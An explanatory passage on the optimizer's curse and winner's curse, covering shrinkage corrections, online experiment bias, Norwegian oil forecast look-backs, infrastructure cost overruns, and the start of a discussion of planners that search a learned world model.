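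One example involves two methods of teaching mathematics, each of which works better in some school districts. Researchers test both methods in every district, pick the one with the higher average score in each, and average those winning scores to predict the national result.

Suppose the methods are equally good everywhere and each district's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winning score in each district is then too high by 1.13 points on average. Averaging over more districts doesn't remove this bias, because selecting the winning scores leaves mostly upward errors, which don't cancel. Testing more pupils in each district would reduce it.

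Rogard and colleagues compared two corrections. The parametric bootstrap treats the estimates as the true values, simulates new data from them, measures how far the highest simulated score exceeds its assumed true value, and subtracts that amount from the actual highest score. Hierarchical Bayesian inference uses data from all the districts to estimate how much each method's results vary, then shrinks each district's estimate accordingly.

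In simulations with 20 districts and three observations of each method per district, the bootstrap and shrinkage removed similar amounts of bias, but the bootstrap made the estimates more variable and shrinkage made them less variable. Shrinkage improved the forecast more reliably than it improved the choice of method. When the methods were nearly equal on average and the data were very noisy, choosing by the shrunken estimates could do slightly worse than choosing the method with the higher raw score.

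Gelman (2026), in a blog post called *The optimizer's curse*, recalls that Rogard and colleagues worked independently of Smith and Winkler, whose article he considers the better of the two. Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while Rogard and colleagues studied many choices between two options each. Gelman, too, stresses that the curse makes the valuation optimistic but does not imply that the decisions are bad.

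That is true of the school example, where every district makes the same kind of choice. It can fail in a tree with several stages, because an inflated value from a late choice becomes an input to an earlier one. Suppose a firm can commit to one plan now or keep five others open and choose among them later. Each of the six plans is worth 100, but the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10. The single plan's estimate averages 100, but the analyst values the flexible route at the highest of five estimates, which averages 111.6. Even if keeping the plans open costs 5, the flexible route looks better about 71 percent of the time, and the firm then pays 5 for no benefit. Flexibility can be worth buying when the plans really differ in value or the firm will learn more before it chooses. Even then, the tree will exaggerate its value unless the analyst shrinks the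 estimates before working backwards.

### A prior that fits

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that shrinkage is guaranteed to remove the disappointment only if the prior matches the real spread of true values. In the ten-option example, the firm halved its estimates because it believed that true values and errors were equally spread out. The table shows what happens if the firm is wrong about the spread of true values, with errors of standard deviation 1 throughout.

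| Standard deviation of true values | Highest estimate | True value of the chosen option | Firm's forecast after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 2.75 | 1.72 |

If the options differ less than the firm thinks, halving removes only part of the overestimate. If they differ more, the forecast is too low by 1.03, whereas the raw estimate was too high by only 0.69. Correcting with a bad prior can therefore be worse than not correcting at all. In this example it makes only the forecast worse, but when the estimates differ in accuracy, it can also rank the wrong option first.

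Readers raised the same difficulty in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. One worried that the remedy might hide old mistakes, since the prior is itself an estimate. Another gave an example that suggests where a prior can come from. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with an estimate of how many coins they hold. One label reads 50 and is reliable. The other nine read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each is the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of these nine boxes, so the box labelled 50 holds the most, even though the one labelled 60 looks best.

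Someone who knew only the labels and the dice could have guessed this. The difference between two such rolls has a standard deviation of a little over 8, and the nine labels have a standard deviation of about 8.5. The dice therefore account for nearly all the variation, and there is no sign that the boxes differ. It is sensible to revise all nine values to close to their average of 48.6, which makes the reliable box the best choice.

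This approach, called empirical Bayes, estimates the prior from the options themselves or from similar ones in the past. It works best with many comparable options and a good idea of how noisy the estimates are, and a firm choosing among three unusual projects has neither. With nine boxes, the spread of the labels is uncertain, and real differences of a few coins could easily have gone unnoticed.

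Ben-Haim asks where the distributions would come from, and proposes a method that needs no prior. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable result, divides each estimate's margin above that minimum by the estimate's usual error, and takes the option with the highest score. For the two options with estimates of 10 and 8 and errors of 10 and 2, a minimum of 5 gives scores of (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5 and (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5, so the chooser takes the option with the more accurate estimate, as with shrinkage.

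However, the noisy option scores higher when the minimum is above 7.5. With a minimum of 9, the method selects the noisy option because the accurate option's estimate is already below 9. If the prior in the earlier example is right, the noisy option has about a 6 percent chance of reaching 9 and the accurate option about 13 percent, so this is the wrong choice even for someone who cares only about reaching the minimum. Without a prior, the method also cannot produce a corrected forecast, which a firm still needs for its budget.

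### Corrections for online experiments

Internet companies are better placed to learn a prior, because they run thousands of experiments. In an A/B test, a company makes a change for a random group of users and compares them with a group that did not get it. If it launches only the changes with clearly positive results, their measured benefits will be too high on average.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a correction developed at Meta. Ordinary shrinkage uses one prior for every experiment, typically centred on no effect. That works if true effects follow a bell curve, but a few changes may have far larger effects than the rest, and a common prior shrinks these too much. The hybrid method therefore widens the prior for experiments with large measured effects. If *d* is the measured effect, *s* its standard error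 and *τ* the variance of true effects in past experiments, the corrected effect is

$$\frac{v}{v+s^2}\,d, \qquad\text{with}\quad v=\frac{d^2+\tau}{4}.$$

Ordinary shrinkage sets *v* equal to *τ*. The table compares the two methods when *s* and *τ* are both 1.

| Measured effect | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

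The hybrid method shrinks small effects more than ordinary shrinkage does and leaves very large ones almost unchanged. This is reasonable if the errors are normally distributed, since an error of ten standard deviations would then practically never happen. But the method does little to correct a huge false effect caused by a broken measurement.

Mudd and colleagues tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. The uncorrected results differed from the repeat results by an average of 0.00128. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this difference by 12 percent, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21 percent. The repeats contain errors of their own that correcting the first results cannot remove, so the improvement relative to the true effects is probably larger. But all the experiments come from Meta, whose researchers designed the method, and Mudd and colleagues do not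 report how uncertain the improvement is.

In their simulations, ordinary shrinkage was the best method when the prior was right, and it stayed unbiased however strictly the company selected its launches. When a few effects were extremely large, ordinary shrinkage could do worse than no correction, and the hybrid method performed better. Ordinary shrinkage also corrected too much when the company required good results on two related measures, such as clicks and revenue, and then estimated the effect on only one of them. The hybrid method was less biased in that case, but its average squared error was larger.

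Even a good prior doesn't correct for every kind of selection. Mudd and colleagues distinguish between testing many different changes once each and testing a single change many times. In the first case, shrinkage is enough because the prior describes the group the winners came from. In the second, a company that keeps only the successful tests has discarded the evidence against the change. Shrinkage can't recover that evidence, so the company must either include the failed tests or model how it selected the successful ones.

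A simpler check is to measure the chosen option again. Bastani et al. (2026) explain in *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that when the same estimated model selects and evaluates a policy, the errors that led to the selection go uncorrected. A new estimate with independent errors is unbiased for the chosen option because its errors played no part in the choice. It also requires no prior.

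Setting aside half the data for the second estimate makes the original choice less accurate, and Mudd and colleagues object that experiments would have to be larger, so a company could run fewer of them. A firm planning a factory would have to pay for a second study. If it drops each project whose second study is discouraging and stops at the first encouraging result, it is selecting on the errors in the second studies, and its final estimate will again be too high on average.

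## Forecasts compared with outcomes in petroleum and capital projects

A firm can check a forecast without paying for a second study by doing a post-audit, which compares the project's result with the forecast made before approval. Oil companies call this a look-back. If Smith and Winkler's theorem applies, post-audits should show shortfalls on average even if the forecasts were unbiased.

### What a post-audit needs

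Outcomes should be compared with the forecast made at approval, because companies revise their forecasts as new information comes in, and using the latest revision would hide much of the error. Most companies keep the original figures secret, but in Norway the government collects them. First Break's *Norway releases historic data from wildcat wells* traces this practice to a 1996 project on wildcat wells, which test undrilled prospects. The project showed that companies tended to overestimate volumes, and the authorities then made the reporting permanent. Companies must now report the forecast and the result for each wildcat six months after drilling.

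The outcome has to measure the same quantity as the forecast. A reservoir that holds 100 million barrels may yield only 40 million, so comparing recoverable oil with oil in place is meaningless. The outcome can itself be an estimate. KeyFacts Energy notes that the Norwegian figures reflect the operator's view at the time of reporting and leave out anything learned from later wells.

A post-audit also needs a record of the projects the company turned down. Those projects have no outcomes to compare with their forecasts, but their number affects how much disappointment to expect from selection.

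### Discoveries smaller than forecast

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* collects several comparisons of forecasts with outcomes by this government agency and the industry. A company's forecast usually includes a low estimate, which the discovery should exceed nine times in ten, and a high estimate, which it should exceed one time in ten. About 80 percent of discoveries should therefore fall between the two.

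| Discoveries | When companies made the estimate | Average overestimate | Share within the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th to 14th licensing rounds | Applying for the licence | 2.2 times | 20% |
| Wildcats drilled 1990–97 (195 wells) | Before drilling | 2.5 times | – |
| Wildcats drilled 1998–2007 | Before drilling | 2.5 times | – |
| Oil discoveries, 2007–16 | Before drilling | 1.4 times | 58% |
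| Gas discoveries, 2007–16 | Before drilling | 2.1 times | 47% |

Companies might exaggerate their estimates in a licence application to impress the government, so the project on wells drilled from 1990 to 1997 instead used estimates made before drilling. These were no more accurate than the estimates in the applications.

The figures for 2007–16 are lower, especially for oil, but this may not reflect progress. The earlier studies compared whole wells, while the latest compares drilling targets, and one well can have several, so the directorate warns against comparing them directly. The latest study also leaves out "surprise finds", for which the company had made no forecast. Leaving them out makes companies look more optimistic than they were, because these finds exceeded expectations.

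An average factor can also hide how errors are spread. If nine estimates are exactly right and the tenth is 16 times too high, the average factor is 2.5. The share of discoveries that fell outside the estimated range is more informative. In the 2007–16 data, 36 percent of oil discoveries were smaller than the low estimate and 6 percent were larger than the high one. For gas, the shares were 37 and 16 percent.

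Companies were too pessimistic about the chance of finding anything, which partly offset their optimism about size. Suppose a company expects a one-in-five chance of finding 100 million barrels, but the true chance is two in five and the find would be 45 million. The company has overestimated the size by a factor of more than two, but the average volume per well, counting dry ones, is 18 million barrels instead of 20 million. Choosing prospects by estimated value should inflate the estimates of both size and chance of success, so selection alone does not explain why the success estimates were too low. One possible reason is that small finds count as successes, which raises the success rate and lowers the average size.

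The same pattern appears outside Norway. *Recommended practices in exploration assurance* (Bond, Citron and Weaver, 2022) collected 14 look-back studies from basins around the world, covering the mid-1980s to 2015. Far more than a fifth of discoveries fell in the lowest fifth of the forecast range, where accurate forecasts would have placed only a fifth. In Norwegian licence applications, many estimates were ten times too high and some were nearly a hundred times too high. Bond, Citron and Weaver work for a consultancy that advises oil companies on such forecasts, and some of the 14 studies are its own unpublished work.

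Not all forecasts have been too high. Citron (2020) reports in *Performance Tracking* that one large American company underestimated its discoveries from 2012 to 2016, though the underestimation was confined to a single reservoir in one area. Early estimates by the US Geological Survey for the American continental shelf were also fairly accurate.

### How large an overestimate could selection produce?

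*Inevitable disappointment and decision making based on forecasts* analyses a company that accepts every project whose forecast passes a threshold. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be for oil prospects.

Suppose that the sizes of prospects follow a lognormal distribution and that the logarithm of size has a standard deviation *t*. Each estimate is the true size multiplied by a random error whose logarithm has a standard deviation *s*, and for any given true size the estimates are right on average. The company drills only the prospects with the highest estimates. Among those, the average estimate divided by the average true size is

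$$\frac{\Phi(\sigma - z)}{\Phi(t^2/\sigma - z)}, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{s^2+t^2},$$

where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the share drilled (0.84 for the top fifth, for example). The table sets *t* at 1, so a prospect one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as large as the median.

| Share of prospects drilled | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
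| Half | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| A fifth | 1.17 | 1.60 | 2.15 |
| A tenth | 1.25 | 1.95 | 2.99 |

Unbiased estimates can thus produce overestimates as large as those found in Norway, but only if the estimates are very noisy and the company is very selective. When *s* is 1, an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the estimate by 2.7, and even then a company that drills a tenth of its prospects overestimates the ones it drills by a factor of just under two. Whether this happens at real companies depends on how many prospects they turn down, and the Norwegian look-backs do not include that number.

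### Production after approval

By the time a company decides to develop a field, it has drilled into the reservoir and knows much more about it. Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020), in *Production Forecasting*, compared operators' forecasts from this stage with actual production. Norway approved 85 oil and gas fields from 1995 to 2017, and 56 of them had usable oil forecasts. The main test covers the first four years of production at 32 fields, because the others lacked a proper range or had other data problems.

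*Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) extended the earlier study to 71 fields by adding two more years of data and recovering forecasts that had been discarded because of misprints and errors. Of these fields, 66 had four years of production. Both studies shifted each forecast to begin in the year production actually started, so that delays would not count as shortfalls.

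| Production in the first four years | If forecasts were accurate | 32 fields | 66 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate | 10% | 59% | About 40% |
| Below the mean forecast | About 50% | 84% | Almost 70% |
| Within the stated range | 80% | 31% | About 50% |

The results for the 32 fields may look worse partly because Bratvold and colleagues added the variances of the four annual forecasts, which treats each year's error as independent. But a field with less oil than expected will probably fall short every year. If each year's error has a standard deviation of 10, the four-year total has a standard deviation of 20 when the errors are independent and 40 when they are perfectly correlated. The true four-year range could be up to twice as wide as the one they tested. Nesvold and Bratvold mostly used the operators' own cumulative forecasts, which avoids this problem.

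Some of the early operators may also have used "low" and "high" for different probabilities, since the official guidelines did not originally specify them. This would affect the share of outcomes within the range, but not the large shortfall against the mean forecast. About 30 percent of the 32 fields produced less than half of their mean forecast.

Discounting makes early production matter most to a project's value. In a companion article, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (2022), Nesvold and Bratvold discounted the first four years of production at 8.5 percent a year. On this measure, the average field delivered 23.7 percent less than forecast, or 30.6 percent less when they also counted delays.

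The forecast ranges would have been too narrow even if the forecasts had not been too optimistic. When Nesvold and Bratvold lowered all the forecasts until they were right on average, the share of fields within the stated range hardly changed. Fewer fields fell below the low estimate, but the number above the high estimate rose by about as much.

### Later investment and missing fields

After ten years, average production had caught up with the original forecasts, but by then companies had abandoned some of the disappointing fields and invested heavily in the better ones. A field that reaches its forecast only because the company paid for extra wells has not earned the return expected at approval. Both studies therefore concentrate on the early years.

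Audits can also be biased if companies mainly investigate projects that went wrong. The Norwegian data largely avoid this because every operator has to submit forecasts, whether or not its field does well. They still leave out some developments close to existing platforms, for which companies can get an exemption from the full approval process. They also don't cover discoveries that companies decided not to develop.

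Price changes complicate an audit of profits more than an audit of production. If the oil price doubles, a field that produces half its forecast can still bring in the expected revenue, so an audit of revenue alone would miss the error. The number of barrels produced is a more reliable measure, though a higher price also encourages companies to drill more wells than planned.

### Is the overestimate larger when uncertainty is greater?

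Noisier estimates should lead to more disappointment, and they do across the stages of a project. Before drilling, Norwegian companies overestimated discoveries by an average factor of 1.4 to 2.5, while the mean production forecasts at approval were about 1.25 times actual output in the first five years. But companies may also be more selective about which prospects to drill than about which discoveries to develop, so uncertainty may not explain the whole difference.

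Comparisons between fields are less clear. *Production Forecasting Optimism* cites a 2011 study by Nandurdikar and Wallace of nearly 150 major projects. The projects delivered 75 percent of forecast production overall, but those with subsurface problems delivered only 55 percent. This does not show that uncertain fields do worse, because people look for subsurface problems when a field disappoints. The group with known problems would therefore contain many disappointing fields even if all the fields had been equally uncertain at approval.

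In a companion article, Nesvold and Bratvold tried to predict the shortfalls from 16 features of the Norwegian fields, including size, water depth, reservoir complexity and the number of appraisal wells, which companies drill to measure a discovery. None of their statistical models did better than assuming the average shortfall for every field. With so few fields, the models could have missed a modest effect, but the result makes it hard to blame the shortfalls on a few especially difficult reservoirs.

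Carstens (2021), in *BAD NEWS*, reports that the consultant Anders Wittemann checked about 40 Norwegian fields that started producing from 2010 on and found that estimated reserves were on average almost 20 percent higher at approval than after start-up. According to GEO ExPro's *The size of small fields tends to be overestimated*, most of the fields that fell far short were small, and Wittemann suggested that companies had drilled too few appraisal wells there. Bratvold and colleagues found no trend with field size, though they measured early production rather than total reserves. Wittemann's result could also depend on how he sorted the fields. If he used their reserves after start-up, fields whose estimates had fallen would be more likely to count as small.

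Bratvold and colleagues found that forecasts were more optimistic in the years after low oil prices, and suggested that companies might inflate forecasts to get marginal projects approved. But they compared prices with a smoothed curve and tried several time lags, which makes a chance correlation more likely. In the companion article, the oil price two years before approval was one of 16 features and did not help predict the shortfalls.

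### Costs, delays and reference classes

Forecasts of costs and completion dates tend to be optimistic too. Bratvold and colleagues report that Norwegian fields were planned to take an average of two years and eight months to develop, and started producing an average of 202 days late. Sixty-nine percent started late and 17 percent started early. Bratvold and colleagues also cite an estimate that cost overruns, delays and low production together cost 474 billion Norwegian kroner (about 57 billion dollars) from 1995 to 2017.

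Planners of railways and roads have the same problem. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, blames a mixture of honest optimism and deliberate misrepresentation, and describes a remedy called reference class forecasting. The planner bases the forecast on how similar projects turned out, rather than building it up from the details of the project. Planners first used the method in practice to forecast the costs of large transport projects.

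Suppose half of comparable railways cost at most 20 percent more than forecast, and 80 percent of them cost at most 60 percent more. A new line forecast to cost 1 billion dollars then needs a budget of 1.2 billion for an even chance of staying within it, and 1.6 billion for an 80 percent chance.

The method works whether past overruns came from optimism, deception or selection, because the record of completed projects includes the effects of all three. It will be inaccurate if the next project differs from the earlier ones in any of these respects. If a government used to approve nearly all the railways it considered and now approves only a few, it should expect larger overruns than in the past.

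Nesvold and Bratvold applied the idea to oil by averaging the production histories of 19 abandoned Norwegian fields into a typical curve, giving more weight to the fields closest in size to the new one. They then stretched the curve to the new field's expected lifetime and scaled it to the total volume that the operator expected to recover. The low and high forecasts were 0.4 and 1.6 times this curve.

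This crude forecast was right on average and had a more realistic range than the operators' forecasts, which came from detailed reservoir models. It relied on the operators' estimates of total volume, so their geological work was still useful. It mainly corrected how fast they expected to produce the oil.

Nesvold and Bratvold also tried correcting the operators' forecasts directly. For the second to fifth years of production, they multiplied the mean forecast of cumulative output by between 0.7 and 0.9. The correction worked well on fields chosen at random. When they calculated it from fields that started by 2013 and applied it to later ones, actual production still fell well short of the corrected forecasts, because the newer forecasts were even more optimistic.

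### Do companies that check their forecasts improve?

Norwegian operators have reported production forecasts to the government since the 1990s. The forecasts have not become more accurate, even though companies adopted much more sophisticated methods for modelling uncertainty over that period. In Bratvold and colleagues' smoothed curve, production was about 51 percent below forecast for fields approved in 1996, 7 percent above for 2008 and 51 percent below again for 2017. The 2017 figure is uncertain because the newest fields had produced for only a year or two, but Nesvold and Bratvold's larger sample also suggests a worsening trend.

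A company may send figures to a government agency without studying its own mistakes. Bond and colleagues recommend that companies set up a review team outside the business unit that wants to drill. The team would question each estimate before drilling and compare it with the result afterward. They report that Chevron's predictions improved after it introduced such reviews, and cite several other companies with similar experiences.

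These reports have no comparison group. Chevron began its reviews after a period of poor predictions, so some improvement might have followed anyway. Companies whose reviews made no difference also have little reason to report that.

Even companies with review teams do not always pass on what they learn. In a 2015 survey that Citron describes, 37 of 48 teams said they regularly compared forecasts with drilling results. About half of those gave management a yearly summary, and only 40 percent shared the findings with the exploration staff who make the estimates.

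## Telling biased estimates from selection among unbiased ones

If a company's completed projects earn a fifth less than forecast, the forecasters may have been optimistic, or they may have exaggerated to get the projects approved. They may also have been right on average, while the company picked the projects they happened to overrate. A post-audit that covers only completed projects shows the same shortfall in all three cases.

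### Bias plus selection

The average error on the chosen options equals the average error on all the options assessed plus the extra error that choosing adds:

$$E[\text{error on chosen}] = E[\text{error on all assessed}] + \text{selection effect}.$$

The first term on the right is the bias, which would be there even if the company chose at random. The second term depends on how noisy the estimates are and how many options the company compares.

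Suppose a company estimates the value of ten equally good projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are 5 too high on average, and each also has an independent normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of ten such errors averages about 15.4, so the company overestimates its chosen project by about 20.4 on average. If it discovers the bias and subtracts 5 from every estimate, it still chooses the same project and still overestimates it by about 15.4 on average.

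Bias and selection can also have opposite effects, as they did when students undervalued jars of coins on average but the winning bidders still overpaid.

### Optimism, deception or selection

The argument over causes has been sharpest in transport, where projects usually cost more than forecast and new railways attract far fewer passengers. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, a draft of a 2009 article, rejects honest error as the explanation because it should scatter around zero, and because better methods should have reduced it, yet cost estimates had not improved in 70 years. Optimism would explain why the errors mostly go one way, but he doubts a whole profession could deceive itself for decades. He concludes that promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits because their projects compete for money.

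Interviews in Britain and the United States support him. One British planner said "You know that the budget is too low" but explained that it was hard to tell politicians this because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. The interviews are good evidence that misstatement happens, but they do not show how much of the average overrun it causes. A comment in Access Magazine (2016) suggests that many planners convince themselves that the project is right and then come up with figures to match, so they are not lying.

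Flyvbjerg's title describes deception and selection working together. If the projects that look best on paper get funded, the winners will tend to be those with the most exaggerated figures. Suppose the promoters of ten equally good projects exaggerate by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Honest errors add further variation, also with a standard deviation of 10. The winning estimate is then 26.8 too high on average, and 15.9 of that is exaggeration, so an auditor who looked only at winners would find about three times the average exaggeration.

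Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, challenged Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors cannot explain cost overruns because they would scatter around zero. Such errors do scatter around zero across all the projects a government considers, but not across the ones it builds, because a low cost estimate helps a project get chosen. Suppose a government considers three projects with the same true cost and picks the one with the lowest estimate. If each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the chosen project will overrun seven times out of eight. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, report overruns on 86 percent of transport projects, so this frequency alone cannot rule out selection as the explanation.

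Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how large the effect could be using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's national investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, costs exceeded the estimates by about 15 percent on average, and estimated benefits were about 15 percent too high. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, both figures rose to around 30 percent. Studies of real projects had found average cost overruns of 0 to 50 percent.

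The simulation shows that selection could produce overruns of the size seen in practice, but it doesn't show that selection did produce them. Nobody knows how large the errors are across all the projects governments consider. The simulated government also selects projects strictly by benefit-cost ratio, while some studies have found that real governments pay little attention to it. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception occurs and say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

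In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) later acknowledged that selection might inflate overruns even if the estimates were "honest and balanced". They said this was hard to correct for because unbuilt projects have no final cost. They still concluded from 2,062 public investments that forecasts are biased, because the average errors were far too large to be due to chance. But selection would also produce average errors too large to be due to chance, so a significance test on completed projects does not distinguish biased estimates from selection among unbiased ones.

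Selection alone doesn't explain some of the evidence. Flyvbjerg found that traffic on new roads was 9.5 percent higher than forecast on average, and Welde and Odeck (2011), in *Do Planners Get it Right?*, found that planners generally underestimated traffic on toll-free roads in Norway. If high traffic forecasts help a road get approved, selection should make actual traffic fall short of the forecast. Welde and Odeck suggest that planners may have ignored the extra traffic that a new road attracts, which would bias their forecasts downward. These findings also count against the idea that promoters exaggerate every benefit.

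### Tests that separate the causes

The table shows three companies that each choose the highest-rated of ten equally good projects and each find an average overestimate of 20.4. The first company's estimates share a bias of 20.4 and have almost no random error. The second company's estimates are unbiased, but their random errors have a standard deviation of about 13.3. The third is the company in the earlier example. Each row gives the average overestimate expected in a further test.

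| Test | Bias only | Selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rejected projects | 20.4 | −2.3 | 3.3 |
| Project chosen from two | 20.4 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| Project chosen from a hundred | 20.4 | 33.2 | 30.1 |
| Fresh estimate of the chosen project | 20.4 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Only one project, which must go ahead | 20.4 | 0 | 5.0 |

The first test needs outcomes for rejected options, but those outcomes seldom exist. Offshore leases are an exception because rivals drilled the tracts a company lost. Economists could therefore tell that Texaco would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on.

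In transport, the nearest equivalent is the forecast of what will happen if nobody builds the road. *Roads to nowhere* (Nicolaisen and Næss, 2015) examined the accuracy of these "do-nothing" forecasts. *Study Finds Traffic Forecasts Consistently Overestimating Congestion* (Nicolai, 2014), which apparently summarizes the same research, reports that the forecasts systematically overestimated traffic growth and congestion. Exaggerated congestion makes a new road look more useful. Selection would not explain this error where the government decided against building, since governments tend to reject roads whose benefits they have underestimated, but it could explain the error where the government had approved a road and not yet built it.

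Testing whether overestimation grows with the number of options requires records of many decisions, including how many options each involved and how noisy the estimates were. Growth alone is weak evidence for selection, because promoters also have more reason to exaggerate when they have more rivals, and more room to exaggerate when projects are uncertain. The size of the growth is a better test. If selection is the cause, the options are about equally good, and their errors are normal, going from two options to ten should add about one standard deviation of the error to the average overestimate, and going from ten to a hundred should add about one more.

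Eliasson and Fosgerau also derive a test that needs data only from completed projects. Suppose a government builds anything with an estimated value of at least 100, and its estimates are equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. It will build a project worth 90 only when the estimate is 110, so every completed project worth 90 was overestimated by 20. It will build every project worth 130, so its estimates for those are right on average. If selection causes the overestimates, they should be largest for the worst completed projects. However, if analysts have shrunk their estimates towards an average, the same pattern will appear without selection, because shrinkage makes poor projects look better and good ones look worse.

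A fresh estimate made after the choice separates bias from the effect of selection more cleanly, provided that it uses independent data and the same methods, and that the forecasters face the same pressures. If an outside reviewer makes it instead, the figure could be lower simply because the reviewer had no reason to exaggerate.

Swedish records come close to providing this test. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed projects through the national investment plan. The government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so planners make most of the later estimates after the project has effectively been chosen. Estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average from when a project entered the plan to when it was ready to build. But for 276 projects finished from 2004 to 2022, the final cost was on average only 4 percent above the estimate at the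 go-ahead decision.

This counts against a general optimism that affects every estimate. But it does not show that selection caused the low early figures, because many projects grew during planning, and outside promoters had the most reason to understate costs before a project entered the plan. Planners may also have estimated the most likely cost instead of the average. Eliasson found that the most common change in cost was close to zero, while a minority of projects became far more expensive. If three projects in four cost 100 and the fourth costs 300, the most likely cost is 100 but the average is 150. A planner who honestly reports 100 every time will underestimate costs on average, even without optimism or selection.

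Other countries' late estimates may be worse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that costs exceeded the budget set at the formal decision to build by an average of 28 percent. Selection on earlier figures cannot explain that overrun if the budgets were fresh estimates, but it might if planners had only updated the earlier figures, because the old errors could still be in them.

The last test uses projects that have no alternative and that nobody can reject, such as replacing an essential bridge that has collapsed. An average error across a large group of these must come from optimism or a poor method. The test is of little use for detecting deception, because nobody has to exaggerate to get approval for a project that will go ahead anyway. Projects that truly fit these conditions are also hard to find. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that a traffic forecast for a very large project can cost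 several hundred thousand euros, so somebody has usually dropped the weaker ideas before paying for a forecast.

These tests may reveal a bias without showing whether it comes from optimism or deception, since both lead to the same cost overruns and benefit shortfalls, as *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) notes. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the forecasters believed, such as private estimates to compare with the official ones. In Norway, oil companies' estimates just before drilling were no more accurate than those in their licence applications, which suggests that the companies had not exaggerated in the applications merely to impress the government. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that optimism is the more likely cause in small projects that top managers ignore, and political pressure in large, strategic ones. That is a reasonable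 guess, but large projects may also go through more rounds of selection.

### Matching the correction to the cause

Subtracting the same amount from every estimate removes a common bias, but it is the wrong correction for selection. Suppose the third company in the table subtracts 20.4 from every estimate because its post-audits show an average shortfall of that size. Its forecast for the best of ten projects will then be right on average. But if it considers a single project that is worth 100 and costs 90, the estimate will average 105 before the cut and 84.6 after it, and the company will reject the project about 70 percent of the time. Subtracting only the bias of 5 would reduce that to 16 percent.

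The correction for selection has to be larger when estimates are noisier and when more options compete. Shrinkage needs no separate adjustment for the number of options, because a longer list tends to have a higher top estimate, which the same proportional cut lowers by more. In the earlier example where halving every estimate was right, halving lowers the highest of ten estimates by 1.09 on average and the highest of a hundred by 1.77.

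To prevent overruns, governments often add a standard percentage, called an uplift, to every cost estimate. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that this helps with budgeting but doesn't change the ranking of projects unless different classes of project get different uplifts. Raising the threshold for approval increases the average overestimate. When the firm in the earlier example accepted every proposal with a positive estimate, the accepted projects were worth 5.6 million dollars on average, and the firm overestimated their value by the same amount. If it raises the threshold to 10 million, both averages rise to 9.2 million. The accepted projects are better, but a manager who looked only at the shortfalls would think the stricter rule had failed and might raise the threshold again.

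For the same reason, large overruns do not make the estimates useless. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation, projects chosen by very noisy benefit-cost ratios were still much better on average than projects chosen at random. Flyvbjerg and Bester, by contrast, call cost-benefit analysis "worse than worthless" because it misleads the people who rely on it.

Corrections can also accumulate, as they did at Atlantic Refining. Suppose a railway has benefits of 150 and an estimated cost of 100, and similar projects overrun by 40 percent. One uplift raises the estimate to 140, and the railway is still worth building. If the finance ministry doesn't know about that uplift and adds its own 40 percent, the estimate rises to 196 and the ministry rejects a good project.

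Eliasson argues that the cause of the early underestimates matters less, because the solution is the same in every case. Governments should investigate more projects than they can afford and cancel the ones whose costs rise. This would help because the final choice would be based on better information. But the second round is also a selection, so some underestimation of costs will remain.

Deception, unlike the other causes, also calls for checking promoters' figures or making them pay for overruns. Otherwise, a promoter who knows that the ministry will add 40 percent can submit a lower figure to offset it, so the uplift may not work for long. Flyvbjerg also suggests suing some forecasters and perhaps imprisoning a few. An overrun would be poor evidence of deception in such a case, because an honest forecaster whose lowest estimates win approval will also have a record of overruns.

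## Experiments with planners that search a learned model

Researchers who test a planner in a simulator can carry out the rejected plans as well as the chosen one, each from the same starting point, whereas a government cannot build the railways it rejected to see what they would have cost. The researchers can also make the planner search longer and measure how the results change.

### One planning loop

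Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested DINO-WM, a world model that works from camera images. In its Wall task, a simulated agent has to go through a door to reach the place shown in a goal image. The planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), a random search that repeats the same few steps:

1. An encoder turns the current image and the goal image into lists of numbers.
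2. The planner draws 300 random sequences of 25 actions each.
3. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead.
4. The planner gives each sequence a cost, which is the distance between its predicted result and the goal.
5. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost and draws the next 300 from a bell curve fitted to those 30.
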